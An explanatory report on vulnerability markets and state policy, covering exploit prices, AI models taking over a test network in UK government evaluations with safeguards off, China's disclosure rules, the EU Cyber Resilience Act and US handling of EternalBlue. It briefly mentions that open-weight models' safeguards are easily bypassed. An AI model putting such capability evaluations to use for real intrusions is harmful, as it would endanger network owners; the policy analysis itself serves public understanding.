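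Buyers also pay for secrecy. An exploit can become worthless the moment the software's maker learns of the flaw, as the host of Darknet Diaries explains in an episode on brokers, so a buyer wants to be the only customer. But the seller can keep a copy of the code and sell it again, and will still know the flaw whatever the contract says. If the same flaw turns up in somebody else's attack, the buyer has no good way to tell whether the seller cheated or another researcher found it independently. More rediscovery makes this worse, because dishonest sellers can blame it for leaks they caused while honest sellers come under suspicion for leaks they didn't. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that nobody else has an exploit they bought.

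In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components from the company and selling them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, builds hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Williams received about $1.3 million, which is poor evidence of market prices because a thief can afford to sell cheaply. US prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. The case shows that a promise of exclusivity can be weak even when the seller is an established contractor.

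Brokers advertise much higher prices. In 2023 Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a full set of exploits against an iPhone or an Android phone, and in 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhones. A broker can advertise a large number to attract attention and then pay much less, or pay in full only for an exploit that meets demanding conditions. The $500,000 for WordPress is also what brokers reportedly offered, not the price of a known sale. Even so, governments clearly buy many exploits. Of the zero-days that Google caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024, it traced about half to companies that sell to governments.

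### A whole network for $168

WordPress is a single program, but a spy or a ransomware gang often wants to control an entire network. The best recent cost figure for taking over a network comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its hardest test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

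Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 over 12 runs to take over a well-defended network. The fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the cost fell by about 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although a model from the Sol family had found wp2shell in WordPress only months earlier, so being able to break one very popular program evidently did not mean being able to take over a network like this.

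Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that were generous to the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and the network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems and no real users to trick. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

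So $168 is a fair estimate of the cost of using a very good model to move through an unwatched network once it has a way in. It does not include the cost of getting in or of staying hidden.

### Which of an attacker's costs have fallen

The cost of searching for flaws has fallen far more than any other cost. Even if Kues's ten-hour run was lucky, it replaced work that used to take an expert months. But WordPress suited the method unusually well. Its code is public, so the model could read all of it, and anyone can install a private copy to test an attack on. A phone's operating system is partly closed, and testing an attack on it properly takes a collection of real devices.

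Turning a flaw into an exploit has become cheaper too, but less evenly. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, set GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These percentages also measure something less demanding than the reliability an intelligence agency wants. A criminal with 10,000 targets can use an exploit that works four times out of ten, but an agency with one target would worry that a failed attempt might crash the device and alert its owner.

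Reaching a public website costs an attacker almost nothing, which is one reason wp2shell spread so fast. Reaching one official's phone or a machine deep inside a ministry can be expensive. AI probably helps here mostly by persistently trying many simple methods. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four AI companies got into real systems during security tests that summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

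It is much harder to tell whether AI has made it cheaper to avoid detection. There was nobody to hide from on the Zero Energy network, so its results don't settle the question. The answer matters a good deal for who benefits, because a gang that wants to lock a clinic's files only has to stay unnoticed for a few hours, while a spy who wants to read a foreign ministry's mail may have to stay hidden for years.

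The clearest savings therefore go to people who lacked skill and don't mind being noticed. A first-rate intelligence agency already had experts who could find flaws, and AI has not clearly reduced many of its remaining costs, such as that of staying hidden. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen something similar in real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the centre's view that cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones have cut attackers' costs, even though the attackers used no new weaknesses.

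The price also depends on access to a good model. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* points out that Kues could work through an ordinary subscription because OpenAI allowed fairly broad security use of GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike Anthropic with Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives the more permissive version only to vetted security users. For now, that keeps most criminals from working at the $168 price, but probably not for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and that people can easily get around their safeguards. If that gap holds, anyone with suitable hardware could have something like Astra's abilities by about mid-2027.

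### What defenders still pay for

Defenders get the same discount on searching. Kues was working for them, and WordPress could have run the same search itself for $25. Their later costs are different, because someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and get it onto every machine that runs the software.

Even the first of these was slow in the WordPress case. Kues says the model took four hours to write the last part of the attack and that he needed "much, much longer" to understand it. The volume of flaws makes the problem worse. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,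 warns cyber chief*). Every fix removes a flaw that somebody might have been keeping, but it also creates work for the people who have to install it and gives attackers another clue.

Forced updates installed the fix on many WordPress sites with almost no work by their owners. Other sites had automatic updates switched off, or had software so heavily customised that the update might not apply. Searchlight Cyber believes that millions of sites were still vulnerable after the fix came out. If the owners of one million of those sites each spent ten minutes checking and updating, the work would total about 167,000 hours, compared with ten hours for the search that found the flaw.

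AI will probably do some of this work, but Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent damages a stranger's network can move on to the next one, whereas a hospital whose agent installs a bad update may have to cancel operations. The hospital will therefore want a person to check the agent's work, and AI has not reduced the cost of that person's time.

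### Will governments stop paying brokers?

Perlroth's argument, that no government will pay millions for something it can find with a cheap model, looks right for flaws like wp2shell. An agency with a few subscriptions and one competent researcher could run the search itself. A buyer would also have had little time to use the exploit. Three other researchers independently reported the database flaw to WordPress, which fixed it in the same release. The full attack depended on that flaw, so their report alone would have led to a fix that broke it. Anyone who had paid $500,000 for exclusive use could have lost the full amount without the seller doing anything wrong.

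However, rediscovery does not always come in time. Earlier in the summer, Kues's colleagues used AI to help find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web servers. They then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of the flaws for two months. Someone had found that flaw first and benefited from keeping it secret, even in a year when many more people were searching.

The argument is weaker for phones. A full attack on an up-to-date iPhone or Android phone needs several flaws that work together, and it has to succeed silently, on the first attempt, across different models and versions. A buyer is paying for a tested product more than for the idea behind it. Neither model in Irregular's tests could solve the hardest challenges, which fits the view that such products will hold their price. Faster repair could even push prices up. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits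 Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a future in which AI uses up the pool of flaws that agencies draw on. If that happened, the few that still worked on a phone would be scarcer than they are now.

There is evidence on the other side too. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain whatever a web page does, and separately chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. An attack on a phone through its browser usually has to do both. OpenAI did not show that the model could combine them into one silent, reliable attack on a current phone, but a year earlier it would have been natural to assume that each step needed a specialist. Actual sale prices are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they have started to fall. High prices for phone exploits will probably last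 a few more years at most, and they could fall much sooner.

Brokers who only introduce buyers to sellers seem to be in the most trouble, since an agency that can find flaws itself needs them less. Companies that build, test and maintain exploits have better prospects. Some already sell a year's access to everything they find, or a complete break-in service with guaranteed upkeep. These arrangements make more sense when each flaw stays usable for only a few weeks and the customer constantly needs a new one. So governments may well keep spending as much as they do now, but on a steady supply of short-lived exploits and the people who test them.

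How much a government saves will depend on how careful it wants to be. DeSombre Bernsen found that American agencies insist on extremely accurate and stealthy exploits, which makes them expensive, while China's system is less strict and gets more use out of an exploit by attacking with it even after a fix is out. So far, AI has helped the second approach more, whichever country uses it. An agency that accepts failed attempts and some collateral damage can use the cheap exploits now, but one that tries to hit only a single target still has to pay for most of the testing.

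## Laws that send flaws to the state: China's 2021 rules and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

A government can obtain software flaws by ordering companies to report the ones they find, rather than searching for them or paying a broker. China has done this since 1 September 2021, when its Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products took effect. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required a narrower kind of report since September 2026. The stated purpose of both laws is defensive, but critics of the Chinese rules believe that they also supply the country's own hackers with unfixed flaws. If so, even a company that reports a flaw promptly and repairs it in good faith can add to a stockpile.

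### Who has to report what in China

Suppose the printer company from the earlier example sells its program in China, and one of its engineers finds the missing length check. The company must confirm the flaw, start repairing it and tell customers what to do. It must also report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology through a dedicated platform within two days of learning of it, so the ministry will usually know before there is a fix. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, an August 2021 law firm summary by Duan and Xie, lists fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000) for makers that refuse to comply or whose breach does serious harm.

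People who look for flaws in other companies' products can tell the maker, but they can't publish anything until the maker has acted. A researcher who thinks the public needs an earlier warning must assess the risk with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then control publication. Researchers may not exaggerate a flaw or release tools for attacking it, and they need police approval to publish during major national events. They may not give unpublished details to any overseas organisation or person except the product's maker.

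Much of China's regulation is coordinated disclosure with penalties attached, as Dmitri Alperovitch, who chaired a Washington think tank, noted in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. He was most troubled by the requirement to report flaws to the ministry within two days. The ban on sharing flaws overseas is easier to defend. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, read it as blocking the trade in exploits, since researchers could still warn foreign makers. But it also seems to rule out honest foreign intermediaries that pass reports on to makers. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer bug bounties, told The Record that if a Western bounty platform obeyed the two-day rule to keep its Chinese researchers, the ministry would receive flaws in the products of every company that used the platform, including companies with no other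 connection to China.

Accounts differ on whether an outside researcher must also tell the state. Schneier wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must do so, and USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, makes the same claim. Duan and Xie list a duty to report only for makers. The rules merely encourage other people to file flaws with the ministry and three other state databases, one of which belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Duan and Xie's law-firm account follows the provisions most closely, so it is probably right. The difference hardly matters in most cases, because a researcher who wants the printer flaw fixed will tell the printer company, which must then tell the ministry. It matters more when the maker is a foreign volunteer project with no business in China.

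### Alibaba and Log4j

In late 2021 a researcher at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found such a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep records of what they do. The researcher reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. InternetUA recounts that the industry ministry responded by suspending its partnership with Alibaba, although the researcher had followed normal international practice. News reports at the time said the ministry did this because Alibaba had not reported the flaw to it.

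Alibaba could legally tell Apache about the flaw, because the ban on sharing flaws overseas does not cover telling a product's maker. It is less clear whether Alibaba broke the rules by not telling the ministry. Alibaba did not make Log4j, but it may have had to report the flaw if its own products contained the component. The ministry did not have to settle that question, because it could punish Alibaba by withdrawing a partnership instead of imposing a fine. After that, any Chinese company that depended on the ministry's goodwill had good reason to report flaws even when the rules only encouraged it.

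Alibaba's cloud business still cooperated with the ministry after the dispute. In November 2026 it was among the first 18 flaw-collection platforms to sign a code of conduct led by the ministry's database, according to IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

### From the ministry to the security services

The most detailed account of what happens to a report comes from Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They pieced the route together from regulations, membership lists and archived web pages. The evidence gets weaker along the way:

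1. The maker files the flaw with the industry ministry within two days. The rules require this.
2. The ministry passes it to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. The rules require this too.
3. CNCERT shares flaws with the technical partners of a database it runs. Cary and Del Rosso document this from the database's charter and partner lists. The partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, an army contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies both attack and defence.
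4. Hackers who work for the state use the flaws before makers fix them. Cary and Del Rosso infer this. They argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent if they did not" use what they receive.

The last step is plausible, but nobody has publicly traced a particular exploit from a company's report through the ministry to an attack. It is also unclear how quickly the ministry shares a flaw. Cary and Del Rosso write only that it does so "at some point" after receiving it, and a flaw that takes two months to reach a spy may already have a fix. They could not inspect the platform themselves, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use it.

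Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, and called this a "likely" result of China's 2021 rules. This evidence is indirect and covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Cary and Del Rosso also warn that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

The second set concerns the software that runs factories and power plants. CNCERT published a few hundred such flaws a year in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had been telling makers about new flaws, the makers would have released fixes and the flaws would then have appeared in the database. One foreign company told them that it was sending its own flaws to the ministry but getting none back, and that reports from China had fallen sharply. Rivalry between agencies could explain part of the drop, because companies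 that have to report to the ministry have less reason to volunteer the same flaw to CNCERT. Either way, less information seems to have reached the people who could fix the software, which is harmful even if no spy used the flaws.

The evidence is better for an older route that does not depend on the 2021 rules. The Ministry of State Security runs its own flaw database and requires its partner companies to submit flaws to it. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the minimum requirements that partners must together submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical, though actual submissions may differ. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying publication of serious flaws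 so that its hackers could use them first. The database's operators then removed its historical records from the website.

Evidence besides the 2021 rules also supports the claim that Chinese spies get flaws from Chinese companies. Of 103 companies on the industry ministry's partner lists, 48 also supply the intelligence service's database. The rules gave the state a right to be told about flaws that makers find in their own products or hear about from outsiders, which it previously learned of only if somebody volunteered them.

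### Why faster discovery makes a two-day report more valuable

An early report helps an attacker only until the fix comes out. If a finder gives the maker 90 days and the maker uses all of them, the ministry knows about the flaw roughly 88 days before the public does. The 30-day deadlines that Google and Anthropic are adopting would cut that lead by about two thirds, to about 28 days.

But an attacker can now do much more in 28 days, as the Firefox and Windows tests showed. When an expert needed several months to build an exploit, a flaw due to be fixed within a month was often not worth the effort.

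The number of reports should also rise, because a company that uses AI to find ten times as many flaws in a product it sells in China owes the ministry ten times as many reports. This applies to foreign companies too, and Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign names on the list of companies that report flaws in their own industrial products. Flaws found by an American model could therefore end up in a Chinese state database simply because the model's user obeyed Chinese law. A maker could avoid most of this by getting a fix to its customers within two days, but few can do that reliably today.

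### Contests and a small elite

China began trying to keep knowledge of software flaws inside the country well before 2021. Its researchers used to dominate Pwn2Own, an international contest that pays people to break into popular products so that the makers can fix the flaws. In 2017 the police ministry stopped them from travelling to foreign contests. That year the head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, called flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Another security company, Chaitin, said it would instead prioritise submitting flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database. China then set up its own contests, including the Tianfu Cup.

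In 2017 China also started the Robot Hacking Games, government-backed contests in which teams enter programs that find, exploit and patch flaws automatically. In *Robot Hacking Games*, Cary (2021) expected that fully developed programs of this kind would let defenders patch flaws as quickly as anyone found them, and would make it easier to find flaws before an adversary did. China therefore saw the value of automating this work before language models could do much of it.

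A 2024 report from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found that a few elite researchers supply much of the output of China's hacking community. That makes the travel ban look more important, because keeping a few dozen people at home could also keep a large share of the country's best discoveries there. It also suggests that quotas are a poor measure of what the state receives, since a company can meet a quota with minor flaws. If AI models take over more of the search for flaws, the state will depend less on these researchers and have less need to control them.

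### What the rules may cost China's own defence

Chang Che, who wrote the essay on the end of NOBUS, argues that China weakened its own defences by trying to collect flaws to use as weapons. According to InternetUA, he says the rules make it harder for researchers to earn money and professional recognition from their discoveries, and cites the ETH Zurich report's finding that Chinese bounty programmes' payments are often low or uncertain. People who expect little credit or money have less reason to search for flaws or report the ones they find.

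The rules can't be the only cause of low payments, since they encourage makers to reward people who report flaws. The public data on disclosure are also mixed. Mosk reports that 94% of the 2,099 flaws in Chinese companies' products published between October 2025 and September 2026 appear in the international CVE system. But VulDB, an independent issuer acting for researchers, assigned 44% of those CVE numbers, so a good part of the public record doesn't come from the companies.

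In Mosk's figures for the period before Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, sources credited Chinese companies' own teams with finding only 0.2% of the published flaws in their products, compared with 13.3% at the American firms that later got early access to the model. Both shares are probably too low, as is Mosk's overall figure for internal finds. Memory-safety flaws, the kind that AI finds most easily, made up 41% of the Chinese total and 33% of the American one. If that pattern reflects the underlying software, Chinese companies have at least as much to gain from a thorough AI search as their American rivals, and perhaps more to lose if someone else searches their software first.

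Central reporting could also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso note that if Chinese security firms can read the ministry's reports, they can start detecting attacks on a flaw before a fix exists. American firms mostly have to wait until a flaw becomes public or an attacker uses it on one of their customers. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that Chinese firms have this access, but they found that the ministry's mobile-app database has a team that helps companies fix flaws.

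The gain for state hackers and the damage to defence both seem real but hard to measure. China's slow patching of the PHP flaw supports Che's view that the country collects flaws better than it fixes them, but it doesn't show that the 2021 rules are the cause.

### Did China tighten the rules in 2026?

The 2021 rules seem not to have changed, although some accounts describe a tightening in 2026. Mosk states that China has not amended them. *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, from the legal tracker Digital Policy Alert, shows that they were adopted in July 2021 and took effect that September, with no later amendment. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still list them as current law in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Chinese lawyers.

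Mosk also checked whether the Chinese authorities had quietly started holding back more flaws around April 2026. If they had, Chinese companies would have published fewer themselves, and a larger share would have come from independent issuers. Instead, the companies published more, the independent issuers' share stayed the same, and more outside researchers received credit.

The confusion may come from a different law. China amended its general Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, as the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows. CircleID's *China Tightens Cybersecurity Rules to Curb AI and Infrastructure Threats* describes changes from January 2026 that make companies in important industries report more kinds of network incident. The duty to tell the state when something has gone wrong on a network is separate from the duty to report a newly found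 flaw in a product.

The system around the rules did grow. The ministry's platform had five specialist databases in 2023 and a sixth, for AI products, by August 2026, according to ITBear's *覆盖车联网、信创、AI等领域，360入选工信部六大漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026). The code of conduct that Alibaba's cloud business signed in November has 18 articles on how platforms register, manage their users, and collect, assess and publish flaws, according to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). That report describes the code as self-discipline, but the ministry can encourage compliance because it has the power to suspend partnerships.

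### What Europe asks for

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software sold in Europe. Its reporting duties began to apply on 11 September 2026. Makers must report severe security incidents that affect their products, but they must report a flaw only if they learn that somebody is actively exploiting it. Springlex's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* reproduces the Act's definition of active exploitation, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. If the printer company finds the missing length check before anyone exploits it, the Act does not require the company to tell any government.

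Once the duty applies, the maker has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, as Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* sets out. The maker can also say how sensitive it considers the information.

The report goes through a single platform to a national computer-emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where people can buy the product, but it can delay sharing if the risks outweigh the benefits. An EU regulation of April 2026, reproduced by Springlex (2026), allows a delay only where restrictions on handling the report would not reduce the risk enough. In exceptional cases ENISA receives only limited information at first, but it can recommend wider sharing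 if it sees a danger to the whole market. These provisions mostly limit who sees a report and how soon, rather than what a government may do with it.

The Act also does not require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm a member state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence (cyberresilienceact.eu). This exception could protect a sensitive military system. It might also let a government keep quiet about a flaw that its own spies were using, though the wording leaves its scope unclear.

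Moussouris had objected to this sort of duty before the EU adopted it. Her biggest worry about the Chinese rules was that other countries would copy them. A government that collects unfixed flaws might use them for attacks, and even if it didn't, it would be storing them in one place where an adversary could steal them. Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy China because its government has neither the authority nor the means to defend private networks, so early reports would do little for defence.

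### How much scope matters

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a report | The maker learns of a flaw | The maker learns that someone is exploiting a flaw |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | National emergency team and ENISA |
| Onward sharing | Police ministry and CNCERT | Other national teams, with possible delay |

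The EU's first deadline is shorter than China's, but it applies only to flaws that attackers are already using, which excludes almost all of those that China collects. If attackers soon use about 1% of flaws, as in Mosk's data, a maker that learned of 1,000 flaws would have to report all of them under the Chinese rules and about ten under the EU Act. The EU number could be somewhat higher, because makers sometimes know about attacks that never become public.

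The ten flaws are also of limited use to a spy, since another attacker already has each of them and defenders have started to notice. But Mosk cites research finding that such flaws stay unpatched for a median of nine days after someone detects the attack, and for 34 days on average. A European agency that received a report on the first day could still have a week or more to exploit the flaw. Moussouris's warning therefore applies to the EU platform, but to far fewer flaws.

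The two laws seem to differ more in which flaws must be reported than in who receives the reports. If they swapped reporting triggers and kept everything else, China's ministry would receive only flaws that attackers were already using, and China's hackers would lose most of the advantage that critics worry about. European emergency teams would receive thousands of flaws that nobody else knew about, and even people who trust those teams would have to worry about theft or pressure from their own intelligence services.

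Who receives the flaws that do arrive still matters. In China, there is documentary evidence of a path from CNCERT to an office of the intelligence service, and of that service holding back flaws in the past. The EU platform has no comparable record, but it is only a few months old. Under Springlex's *Article 17 Other provisions related to reporting*, ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications isn't due until September 2028, and it need not reveal whether any government used one of the flaws in an attack.

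## Flaws the US government keeps: EternalBlue to the cryptography findings of 2026

The United States has no equivalent of China's two-day reporting rule. Its agencies find flaws or buy exploits, and officials choose which flaws to report to the software's maker and which to keep. The most notorious one they kept was in Microsoft Windows, and North Korean and Russian hackers both later used it.

### EternalBlue

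The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Its hackers wrote an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. The exploit could take over a machine across a network without a password or a click from the user. Former officials told The Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had gathered a huge amount of intelligence with it. They said that colleagues had asked whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret, but that the agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

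A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers made the theft public. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) dates its first leak of top-secret NSA tools to 2016. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware began using it to spread between computers. It reached about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June and wiped computers in Ukraine, then at shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

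Both attacks spread through the Windows flaw, as the security firm Flashpoint (2017) noted. But NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones, so only part of that $10 billion is due to the flaw the NSA kept. Slow patching also caused much of the harm, since the fix had been out for 59 days when WannaCry struck. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first used it, owners would have had about five years to patch.

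The theft wasn't the only way these tools got out. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using a variant of related NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers leaked anything. Symantec's best guess was that the group had watched an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from what it saw. Neither the thief nor the Chinese group had to find a Windows flaw independently, so the rediscovery rates researchers measured in 2017 understate how often others obtain a secret flaw.

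### How the government decides

The government has had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. An "equity" is an agency's stake in a flaw. The White House published the procedure's charter in November 2017, when The Washington Times (2017) described growing concern about the hoarding of exploits.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the missing length check in the printer program. The charter sets out these steps:

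1. The NSA submits the flaw, provided it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The law firm article *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains that a submission describes the flaw, names the products that have it and recommends what to do.
2. An office called the executive secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five more to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation.
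3. If an agency objects, experts from both sides have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they can't find one, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the printer company within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, officials reconsider it every year.

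The board has members from ten departments and agencies. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have obvious uses for a secret flaw. Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State and the White House budget office have more reason to want it fixed, though Homeland Security also includes investigators who may want to use it. No member represents software makers or foreign users of the affected software. The NSA also runs the executive secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

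In the charter, the United States Government (2017) promises to disclose flaws "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and users would install the fix. It weighs these against how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or police work, and whether another method would work. It also considers relations with industry and allies. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, so two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw without breaking a rule.

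Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, defended keeping some flaws. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the need to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." This is a reasonable argument for having a process instead of a rule that agencies must report everything, but it gives little guidance on how often agencies should keep a flaw for spying.

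### Flaws that never reach the board

Some flaws skip the normal review because of an agreement with a foreign partner or a company, or because they belong to a sensitive operation. The details are in a classified annex. Agencies must still report these flaws to the board's chair, but the other members don't get to debate each one.

A contract can have the same effect. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm for a way into an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the method and did not know how it worked. An agency could therefore avoid a review by choosing not to buy the technical details.

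Little is public about the results of the government's internal reviews. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review in products made or used in the United States, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them. In early 2020 it reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit, so it sometimes gives up a valuable flaw.

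The best official figures are for fiscal year 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosed flaws, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The reconsiderations show that officials do sometimes reverse a decision to keep a flaw, but users remain exposed in the meantime. The number of flaws the government kept is classified, so the share it disclosed can't be calculated from the public figures.

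Even the published part is incomplete. The law requires the office to say how many of the disclosed flaws the makers later fixed, but the office reported that number as unknown. Zetter adds in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the office should have produced a report for every year since 2018 but had released only this one.

### "Nobody but us" in practice

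Officials apply the idea of NOBUS ("nobody but us") when they judge how likely an adversary is to find a flaw. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained it to The Washington Post in 2013. If using a weakness in encryption takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement", he said, officials can assume that only the United States could use it, and so they feel no duty to get it fixed.

Hayden's test was whether exploiting a weakness took scarce means, such as computers, mathematicians or access to the right network cable. A weakness could pass even if others knew about it. The test made some sense when the NSA had more of those means than anyone else, and the RAND figure of 5.7% a year gave it some support for ordinary software flaws too. EternalBlue failed the test badly, because anyone with a laptop could run the exploit once it leaked.

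AI weakens the test where it makes a scarce skill widely available, and it also makes a yearly review look slow. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, if flaws stay secret for 20 years on average, only about 5% become known before the first annual review. If the average is six months, about 86% do, so officials would be reviewing most flaws after they had stopped being secret.

Even before the latest models, buyers could rarely be sure that an exploit was theirs alone, DeSombre Bernsen found. The NSA now also has to guess which flaws other people's models can find.

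### What the NSA does with AI models

Press reports in 2026 have said that the NSA has been using Claude Mythos and that Anthropic has placed engineers at the agency. Some raise the possibility of using the model to find ways into foreign networks as well as to check American ones. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and no public evidence ties a particular US attack to a flaw the model found.

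In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, though the deputy director would not say which companies take part. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says without naming sources that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

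Testing a model is hard to separate from using it for espionage. An agency that wants to know whether a model can find flaws in Windows has to set it to look for them, and a good result is a list of flaws that Microsoft may not know about. The important question is what the agency does with that list.

### Does a flaw found by a model enter the process?

The charter covers flaws that agencies discover or learn about, and it makes no exception for flaws found by software. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find the printer flaw, the agency has to submit it unless one of the classified exceptions applies.

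If Anthropic finds the flaw and tells the printer's maker, the process doesn't apply, because a flaw the maker already knows about counts as public. It's harder to say what happens if an AI company tells the NSA before the maker. On a plain reading, the government has learned of a new flaw and should review it. But a partnership agreement could exempt the flaw from review, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether it had.

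The number of flaws is a problem too. A board that spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,500 or so serious flaws from defenders' first six weeks with Mythos would need 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks. In practice, the agencies would settle most cases without a meeting. That could help defenders if the agencies agreed to disclose by default, but tired officials could also approve whatever the submitting agency recommends.

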